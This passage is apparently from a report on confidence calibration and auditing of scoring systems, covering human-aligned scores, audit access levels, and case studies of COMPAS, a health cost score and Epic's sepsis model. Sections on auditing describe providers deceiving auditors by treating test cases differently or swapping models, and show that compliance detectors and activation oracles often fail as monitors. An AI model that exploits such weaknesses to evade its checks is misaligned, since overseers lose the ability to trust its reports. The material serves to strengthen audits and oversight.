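| Analyst's own confidence | Model: 0.93 | Model: 0.945 | Model: 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
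| Low | 90% | | |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | |
| High | 99% | 90% | 99% |

The model is perfectly calibrated. For example, 94.5% of the 200 alerts with a score of 0.945 are false matches. The analyst's opinion is also informative, because the share of false matches rises from 90% to 94.5% to 96% as the analyst's confidence increases.

The bank accepts one wrong clearance for every 49 right ones, so it wants to clear the three cells with 99% and investigate the rest. The analyst would then have to clear an alert scored 0.945 when moderately confident but refer it when highly confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational reviewer never becomes less willing to clear an alert as the system's confidence or their own rises. Such a reviewer can safely clear only the 100 alerts in the bottom right corner, because any rule that adds another of the 99% cells also clears the 100 alerts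 between them, ten of which are true matches. The other 200 low-risk alerts therefore go to an investigator.

The score lacks human alignment, which means that the true probability never falls when the model's and the reviewer's confidence both stay the same or rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that calibrating the score separately at each level of the reviewer's confidence is enough to achieve this. This is a form of multicalibration in which the reviewer's confidence defines the groups. In the example, every alert would get a new score of 0.90 or 0.99, and the analyst could simply clear those at 0.99. The bank would have to record the analyst's confidence before showing the score, and it would need enough outcome labels at each confidence level.

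The evidence that this matters in practice is weaker than the proof. The 2023 paper analysed existing data on 471 people who did four tasks with AI advice. The advice helped them rank cases better in every task, but they outperformed the AI alone only in recognising American cities, the task where alignment was best. In predicting incomes, where alignment was worst, they did almost exactly as well as the AI, scoring 79.9% against its 80.0%. This score is the usual measure of ranking ability, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The four tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

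*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it.

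That comparison does not fully isolate the effect of alignment, because changing the cards also changed the evidence people had. A fourth group saw cards selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with scores that the researchers had recalibrated to improve alignment. Recalibration raised the rate of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. It had removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a better correction might achieve more, but a bank should not expect a large gain from this method yet.

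Alignment may also make it easier for reviewers to learn how to use a score. Without it, according to Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, a reviewer may have to learn the right decision separately for every combination of their own confidence and the system's score. Three levels of human confidence and 100 possible scores give 300 combinations. With perfect alignment, the reviewer needs to learn only three score thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence. The proof assumes that the reviewer finds out the true answer after every case, but a bank usually learns it only for the alerts that someone investigates.

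## Auditing with limited access to the model

Auditors often get the scores for a calibration test from the company that built the model, so how much they can trust the result depends on what that company provides.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's report | Whether the figures are consistent and the sample is large enough | The scores, the labels and the choice of cases |
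| Decision logs | Calibration on past cases that have outcome labels | That the logs are complete and unaltered |
| Right to submit test cases | Calibration on the auditor's own labelled cases | That the deployed model answered, and handled the test like ordinary work |
| Weights, training data and activations | Calibration on any labelled cases, in private, and whether the developer trained on them | That customers' cases go to the same model |

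### Reports and decision logs

A report that gives only an ECE leaves the auditor little to check. If it also gives the number of cases, the mean confidence and the number of correct decisions in each bin, the auditor can recalculate the ECE and test whether chance could explain the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

A reported ECE can also be suspiciously low. Suppose a supplier reports an ECE of 0.0025 on 400 alerts, with the same three scores in the same proportions as in the earlier example. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.018 on samples of this size, and an ECE of 0.0025 or less only about 2% of the time. The supplier may have measured the error on the same cases it used for recalibration.

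Decision logs are stronger evidence because they record the scores that the deployed system gave. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that these audits must use historical data, and may use test data only if there is too little history for a statistically significant result. An audit may leave out some periods if it discloses this publicly. In a calibration audit, an omitted period could hide the effects of a faulty update. A bank can check for missing entries by comparing the log with its own count of payments.

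Logs cover only the cases the system received. If a bank had few payees whose names have Turkish spellings last year, an auditor cannot tell from that year's log whether the scores are calibrated for them.

### Submitting test cases

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors almost always need at least the right to choose inputs and see the outputs. Developers can build very different models from the same training data, the same training procedure or the same architecture, so none of these shows how the finished model behaves. With test cases, the auditor of the payment model could submit 500 Turkish spellings with known answers. (The results would need adjusting for the different mix of cases.)

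The auditor also needs to know whether the model being tested is the one used for customers. This is fairly easy to check if the model always gives the same score for the same input. The auditor picks 300 logged payments at random and submits them again. If every score matches the log to the last decimal, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that the tested model would fail to reproduce at most about 1% of the logged scores. This assumes that the provider reruns the payments instead of looking up the old scores.

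Language models are harder to identify because their answers vary. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) tested several ways to check from outside whether a provider runs the model it advertises. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The classifiers were right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the models about themselves revealed their model family, but questions about size or precision got correct answers less than 5% of the time. The probabilities that a model assigns to its words are better evidence, but four of the eleven providers the researchers surveyed in March 2025 did not supply them.

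A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), needs only the returned text from the provider, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights to calculate how likely that model was to produce that text. The test must also allow for legitimate differences in how providers run the same model, which could otherwise look like a substitution. If an auditor cannot establish which model answered, a good calibration result applies only to the test session.

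### When the provider knows the test cases

A provider that recognises the test cases can handle them differently from ordinary ones, and a few changed answers may change the audit's result. In the earlier test of 500 payments cleared at 0.99, the system would fail the exact binomial test with ten errors but pass with nine. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that the risk is greater when the provider receives all the questions before it has to answer any. To guard against this, auditors can use what they already know about the task to judge whether the answers are plausible.

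*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the test inside a larger set of cases. The provider runs its model on the whole set and commits to the answers. The auditor then fetches some of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. The auditor also includes a few "canaries", cases for which it already knows the model's genuine answer from another source.

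In calculations by Godinot and colleagues for three datasets, hiding the test cases often roughly doubled the chance of detecting altered answers. The chance remained very small in a dataset where the smallest group made up only 8% of the cases, even with 50 canaries. Retrieval takes only about 28 milliseconds per query from a 128-megabyte database. The study examined whether two groups receive favourable decisions equally often, not calibration. The method should also work for calibration audits, which likewise depend on the provider answering a set of cases honestly, but the detection rates might differ.

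### Weights, training data and activations

An auditor who has the model's weights can run it on as many cases as needed without showing the provider the test. The auditor can use the training data to check whether the developer fitted or recalibrated the model on any of the test cases. Details of the training procedure can help the auditor decide which faults to look for. For example, a language model is likely to be overconfident if its developer rewarded it only for right answers.

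None of this proves that the provider uses those weights for its customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and includes this check in the second. At the first level, auditors query the system for a few weeks or months and largely accept what the company tells them, so they cannot detect intentional concealment. Only the fourth level, with continuous verification and tamper-evident logs, is meant to withstand a company determined to deceive its auditors, and according to the paper it is not yet feasible.

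The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the others. Auditing one payment model would take much less work, but a short audit would leave the same questions unanswered. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. A statement that "the scores are calibrated" means much less if the auditor saw only a log the supplier had selected.

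### Confidential Guardian

A provider could make its model report low confidence for chosen people and use that as a reason to refuse them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for this manipulation that keeps the model secret. The model's answers can still be right, so an accuracy test would miss the problem, but a calibration test can detect it because the model is right much more often than its reported confidence implies.

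Auditors can check a model without seeing it by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information. The proof must succeed when the statement is true, and a dishonest prover must have practically no chance of proving a false statement. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The insurer could prove that the model is accurate on a dataset the auditor chooses without handing over the model.

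In Confidential Guardian, the provider first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a commitment as a short fingerprint of the data, which the provider cannot change afterwards without detection. The auditor supplies a reference dataset, a set of cases with known answers. For every case, the provider proves that the confidence score came from running the committed model. The protocol then sorts the cases into bins by confidence and keeps hidden totals for each bin. A bin passes if

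|right decisions − sum of stated confidences| ≤ α × number of cases

where α is a tolerance that both sides know. Suppose a bin holds 200 cases with a mean confidence of 0.65, and 180 of the decisions were right. The confidences add up to 130, so the difference is 50. With a tolerance of 0.05 the limit is 10, and the bin fails. The auditor learns only whether the whole model passed, not the individual scores or even which bin failed.

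Rabanser and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions whose confidence they had deliberately lowered for one group. The last column is their time per case on a laptop multiplied by the number of cases. The times for the two sets of photographs are estimates.

| Data | Reference cases | ECE, ordinary model | ECE, altered model | Gap in the affected bin | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
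| Artificial points | 420 | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 14 seconds |
| Loan repayment | 9,000 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 1 hour |
| Income | 9,769 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 2 hours |
| Age from photographs of faces | 4,741 | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 18 days |
| Objects in photographs | 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | Under 39 days |

The loan and income results show why the protocol checks every bin. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, and both altered models have an ECE in that range. The calibration errors are noticeable only in the affected bin, where they are 11 and 9 percentage points.

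Choosing the tolerance is harder than it may appear from the table. A limit of 0.03 on every bin would also fail three of the five ordinary models, because their average gaps exceed 0.03 and so each must have at least one bin above the limit. Small bins can also fail by chance. Because models are often miscalibrated by accident, Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof of manipulation. When they lowered the group's confidence less, the gap was smaller and harder to detect.

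### What the reference set has to contain

The proof covers only the cases in the reference set. Detection became steadily less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected people from that set. The loan data included about 190 of these people among 9,000 cases. A random reference set of 500 loans would include only about 11 of them, so an auditor who suspects that a group is at risk should deliberately include more of its members.

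A reference set supplied by the auditor gives stronger evidence but is harder to collect, and the provider should commit to its model before seeing it. The protocol can instead use hidden data from the provider, but then the auditor has to trust that these cases are representative. In either case, the cryptography does not check whether the outcome labels are right. If reviewers have wrongly labelled some true matches as false, the calculated calibration error will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

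A provider could also commit to one model and use another for its customers. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) addresses this with a fairness auditing system that also proves the committed model answers the vast majority of customers' queries. A bank would need a similar guarantee for calibration. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that when several auditors pool their results, a proof can show that the calculation is correct but not that an auditor has reported the model's real answers.

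### The cost of proofs for larger models

A small model that clears payments using a dozen recorded features is probably closer to the loan model than to the image models, so a proof could be practical. Proofs for large language models take much longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters took close to 15 minutes on a data-centre processor. At that rate, proving 3,000 payment decisions would take about a month.

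The computation needed to produce a proof may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second, although differences in security and hardware make the figures hard to compare. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most, so the provider does nearly all the computation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes a method that reduces the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the calculation. The provider commits to every intermediate number in the network. The auditor then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks each step along it against the true weights. This reveals some of the network's internal numbers, so it is not a zero-knowledge proof. The method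 is designed to catch a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, so it might miss a version that gives a confidence of 0.99 where the original gave 0.97, a difference that matters to a bank.

Trusted hardware is another option. A protected part of a processor certifies which program it ran, with little loss of speed, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

### Activation oracles

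An auditor with access to a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes for a case, still has to interpret them. One recent tool for this is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor might ask the oracle whether the payment model is using a customer's nationality. The oracle usually gives an answer, so the auditor needs to know how likely that answer is to be right.

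Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with secret words. They used copies of a language model that developers had trained to give hints about one of 20 words but never to write it. They fed the activations to an oracle and asked it for the word. They asked 6,000 such questions of each of four oracles, which had 8 billion to 27 billion parameters, and compared five ways of attaching a confidence score to the answers. In the table, a ranking ability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

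| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice from the list of 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

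The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote 100 almost every time, although it was right on only 22% of the questions. In one example where the secret word was "blue", another oracle gave 100% confidence to both a right and a wrong answer. The agreement method gave 75% to the right answer and 10% to the wrong one.

Giving the oracle a list of possible answers helped most. Without the list, it often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password" even when its activations contained information about the right one. When given the list for the questions it got wrong this way, it chose the secret word in a third to a half of cases.

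An auditor who wants to know which of 12 recorded features influenced a payment score can list the possible answers, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault has neither such a list nor labelled examples of the fault. Torrielli and colleagues consider the second case the most important for auditing, and the hardest. They suggest using the scores only to decide which answers to check by hand first. Recalibration with labelled examples lowered nearly every method's expected calibration error, but it could not improve a poor ranking.

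An oracle's accuracy also depends on which layers of the network the auditor can see. One of the larger oracles was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% with activations from halfway. For another model, the best of the three depths tested was a quarter of the way through. If a supplier releases only the layers nearest the output, an oracle may miss information that is easier to read in earlier layers. All four oracles were trained with the same recipe and looked for artificial secrets, so the exact figures may not apply to a payment model.

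### Detectors that ignore the rule

Some companies use automatic detectors to check whether a language model's output complies with a written rule. The detector may be a separate model, called a guard, or a probe that reads the monitored model's activations. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested whether such detectors use the rule at all. Their own probe needs only about ten pairs of examples to set its direction:

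score = a · (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|

Here a is the list of activations for a case, m₁ is the average activations for compliant examples, and m₀ is the average for violations. A higher score means the case is more similar to the compliant examples.

The probe had learned to recognise descriptions that sound like violations. On a collection of cases from 20 regulatory fields, its ranking ability was 0.952. This rose to 0.955 when the researchers deleted the rule from every case and refitted the probe, and substituting a rule from an unrelated field gave the same result. Ranking ability fell to 0.563 when the cases included the rule but no description of what happened.

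The public benchmarks had hidden this weakness. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven public compliance benchmarks and found that a simple word-frequency model that ignored the rule could solve four of them, with a ranking ability of about 0.90 to 0.98. A detector can therefore do well on these four benchmarks without comparing the facts with the rule.

A fairer test crosses two rules with two situations. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least a year. Keeping data for 400 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, while deleting it after 30 days does the reverse, so the answer can't be determined from the rule or the situation alone. On 200 sets of this kind, the guards and the original probes had a ranking ability of 0.50 to 0.54, and the best probe refitted to the new cases reached 0.67. A general language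 model scored 0.51 when it had to answer at once, but the test was solvable, since the model scored 0.85 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step.

One guard received the rule through a channel designed for it and identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the same conduct, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. An auditor who saw the correct citation might easily assume the guard had applied the clause.

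The detectors' thresholds did not transfer well. At their original settings, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of regulatory violations, but they did much better after the researchers adjusted the thresholds using local examples. Using a fixed threshold for the probe across fields raised its false-alarm rate to between 77% and 94%. The probe also requires access to the monitored model's activations, so it is better suited to a company checking its own system than to an outside auditor.

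### Checking the auditor's own instrument

An auditor who uses an oracle or a probe needs to calibrate it like any other source of confidence scores. For the question about nationality, the supplier could train some copies of the payment model to use nationality and others to ignore it. The auditor would run the oracle or probe on all the copies without knowing which ones used nationality, then compare its stated confidence with the share of answers it got right. As with recalibration, the auditor should set the threshold on one group of copies and test on another.

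The test should also include copies in which the obvious clue is misleading. For example, some copies that ignore nationality could still process many foreign names, so an instrument that reacts only to the names would misclassify them. Even if the instrument made no mistakes on 60 copies, the rule of three would support only the claim that its error rate is below 5%. Supporting a confidence of 0.99 would take about 300 copies, which only someone with the weights and training data could realistically produce.

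## What checks of deployed scoring systems have found

Outsiders have tested several deployed scores, with very different kinds of access. Reporters tested a criminal risk score using public records, a hospital gave researchers the inputs and outputs of a health-care score, and other hospitals compared a sepsis alarm with their own patients' records. The developers disputed all three results, arguing about either how to measure errors or what the score was supposed to predict.

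### COMPAS: unequal errors, similar predictive values

COMPAS gives US defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016). COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, but the reporters combined medium and high.

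| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 or more, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored 4 or less, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a new arrest, among those scored 5 or more | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that similar shares of the high-risk defendants in each group reoffended (the last row). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both were right, because these measures cannot all be equal across groups with different base rates, as Chouldechova's formula implies.

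Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS with a fuller analysis of ProPublica's data. A COMPAS score is a rank, not a probability, so nobody can test whether a 7 means a 70% risk. They instead tested whether white and black defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate. Among defendants rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. The scores also ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.70. A regression found no significant racial difference in slope or intercept.

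That regression also held age and sex constant, which a judge who sees only the score cannot do. Without that adjustment, the rearrest rate among defendants labeled low-risk was six points higher for black defendants than for white ones. The gap is about 3.5 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, though some of it may arise because "low" covers four different scores.

Flores and colleagues also objected to combining the medium and high risk categories. If only scores of 8 or more count as high risk, the false positive rates fall to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the rate for black defendants goes from about twice the rate for white defendants to almost three times.

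### What reanalysis of the COMPAS data settled

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica collected arrest records up to 1 April 2016, so only defendants scored by 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Among defendants scored after that date, ProPublica dropped those with no new arrest but kept those with one. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

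| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rate stays the same because it counts only people with no new arrest, whom the error did not affect. The false negative rate barely changes because the extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's main finding still holds, but the rearrest rates at every score were too high, including those that Flores and colleagues used to defend the tool. This kind of mistake affects calibration more than error rates. A bank would make the same mistake if it included last month's clearances only where someone had already reported an error.

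ProPublica checked 400 random cases in its COMPAS data and found that 3.75% linked a score to the wrong criminal record. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which tried to reconstruct parts of the secret COMPAS formula, suggests that the scores may often be miscalculated.

It is harder to tell whether arrests measure crime equally well in both groups. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a numerical example in which 3% of each group commits violence, but heavier policing gives the nonviolent members of one group more recorded risk factors. The same flag is then right more than half the time in the less-policed group and 11% of the time in the other. In real data, heavier policing could also lead to more rearrests, which would make the flags look more accurate than they were. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applied three causal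 methods to the COMPAS data and found significant bias against Black and Hispanic people with each. Reanalysis has settled the arithmetic in the original dispute, but researchers cannot tell from arrest records alone how many crimes went unrecorded in each group.

### A health score calibrated for cost but not for illness

Health systems in the US use commercial scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to examine one of the most widely used scores. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

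The score predicted a patient's medical costs in the coming year. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs but different health.

| Outcome label | Where on the score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

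An auditor with only the cost records would have passed this score, but it fails when checked against illness, because Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to unequal access to care and differences in how the health system treats Black patients. If the hospital had replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

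Like cost, a count of chronic conditions can understate how sick a patient is, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by training new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome to predict. They measured the results on the third of patients they had kept out of training. In the top 3% of scores, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions made the model only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic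 conditions model.

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the product, replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). The model did predict cost well, but the hospital was using the score to find patients who needed care. New York's regulators told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

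Optum repeated the analysis and got the same results, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but it called the conclusion misleading because doctors also help choose the patients. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, the doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random within each score level and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions had been chosen within each level. The researchers later worked with Optum on a version that used other variables besides cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

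Even with a better label, people must still decide who should get a scarce place. Petersen and colleagues show that a cut-off can select far fewer people from one group than its share of the need would suggest, even when the score is calibrated and ranks people equally well in both groups.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, sells a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the first version on patients admitted to their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Jercich reports the main results in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model's ranking ability was 0.63, which the researchers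 called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, and its calibration was poor. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of the 7% who developed sepsis. These figures imply that about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis.

Epic answered that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that every hospital needs to tune the threshold to its staff. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The threshold cannot explain the ranking ability of 0.63, though, because that figure covers all thresholds. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more.

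Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but used a definition based on billing codes. These codes record what a hospital charged for and are a poor guide to when the illness began, so a high score that appears after treatment has started can count as a successful prediction. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

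Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version in which ranking ability ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### The second version at five health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital trains on its own patients. In Epic's internal tests at three sites, the model's ranking ability was between 0.83 and 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems that were using it. The new version did better than the first at all four, and better than Epic had reported at two of them.

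| Health system | Ranking ability | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same sepsis score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The score ranked patients best at MetroHealth but produced more false alarms per case there than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients as among Oregon's.

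Two choices in the analysis affect these figures. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting those patients as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught from 60% to 42%. The researchers also counted an alert as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. At Michigan, only one high score in 69 came within the four hours before sepsis began.

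Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the sepsis prediction model on 198,494 hospital stays and emergency visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing the scores to clinicians. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they compared these scores with three standard definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Share of patients | Ranking ability | ECE |
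|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, the definition for which it was worst calibrated. An ECE of 0.05 is higher than the 0.029 that a model would have under Sepsis-3 if it gave every patient a risk of zero, since 2.9% of patients had the condition. Understating the risk could not produce an average gap above 0.029, so the scores must overstate it for many patients. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

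The many easy cases also raise the overall ranking ability. About two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among those admitted, ranking ability under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, but a lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where the decision itself determines which outcomes are known. Even the large study of EU banks by Casellina and colleagues could compare predicted and actual defaults only for borrowers the banks had accepted.

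Suppose a lender's model gives 1,000 applicants a 0.80 chance of repayment each. Loan officers approve 700 after reading the files, and 630 of those borrowers repay. That 90% repayment rate makes the model seem underconfident, but the officers probably refused the applicants whose files looked worst. If the lender raised the score to 0.90, it could badly overstate the chances of applicants like those it had refused.

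An auditor can bound the true rate without making any assumption about the refused applicants. If s is the share of cases with known outcomes and o is the repayment rate among them, the rate for all applicants lies between

s × o and s × o + (1 − s)

Here the repayment rate across all applicants would be 63% if none of the refused applicants had repaid and 93% if all of them had. This range is wide, but it would be enough to reject a stated confidence of 0.95. If the auditor assumes that the refused applicants were no more likely to repay than the accepted ones, the upper limit falls to 90%.

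Random approvals narrow the range much further. If the lender approves 50 of the 300 refused applicants at random and 25 of them repay, it can estimate that about 150 of the 300 would have done so. That gives 780 repayments out of 1,000, or 78%, with a margin of about 4 percentage points, so the original score of 0.80 was probably fine. The lender pays for this knowledge with 25 bad loans. It can reduce the cost by making the experimental loans small or by excluding the very riskiest applicants, but then the estimate does not cover the applicants it excluded. (In sanctions screening the missing labels are those of cleared payments, which a bank can have reviewed without taking a new risk.)

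If the lender's model makes the decision alone, with a fixed threshold, no applicant below the threshold gets a loan, so the auditor has no outcomes for those scores. The auditor can then only guess at calibration below the threshold by extending the curve from the accepted applicants.

This problem partly applies to COMPAS, because defendants can rarely be arrested again while they are in jail. In one analysis, ProPublica did not count time in custody as time at risk. This adjusts for the lost time, but it works only if the defendants whom judges detained would have behaved like those with the same score whom judges released.

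### Scores that change the outcome, and labels that record decisions

An effective alert can make an accurate model appear to overstate risk. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of sepsis, the model predicts 30%, and the alert leads doctors to treat them early. If treatment prevents a third of the expected 30 cases, 20 patients develop sepsis, and an auditor would conclude that the model overstates risk by 10 percentage points.

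An alert can also make a scoring system look more accurate than it is, because the doctor's response can count as evidence of sepsis. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection, which Wong and colleagues identified from a laboratory culture and doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient meets that part of the definition.

Dutta and colleagues avoided both effects by keeping the scores hidden. At the four health systems in the other study, alerts came from the second version while the first ran unseen. Any cases that the alerts prevented would have counted mainly against the second version, yet it still did better. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the hospitals introduced the second version, which suggests that the alerts had little effect on the comparison.

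A hospital already using the alerts can hide them for a random sample of patients and test calibration on that sample. This is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. When withholding an alert would be unethical, researchers can check whether the intervention changed outcomes enough to distort the calibration test. Obermeyer and colleagues did this because the care programme was meant to improve the health of the highest-scoring patients. Their tests ruled out a large effect on the health measures they used.

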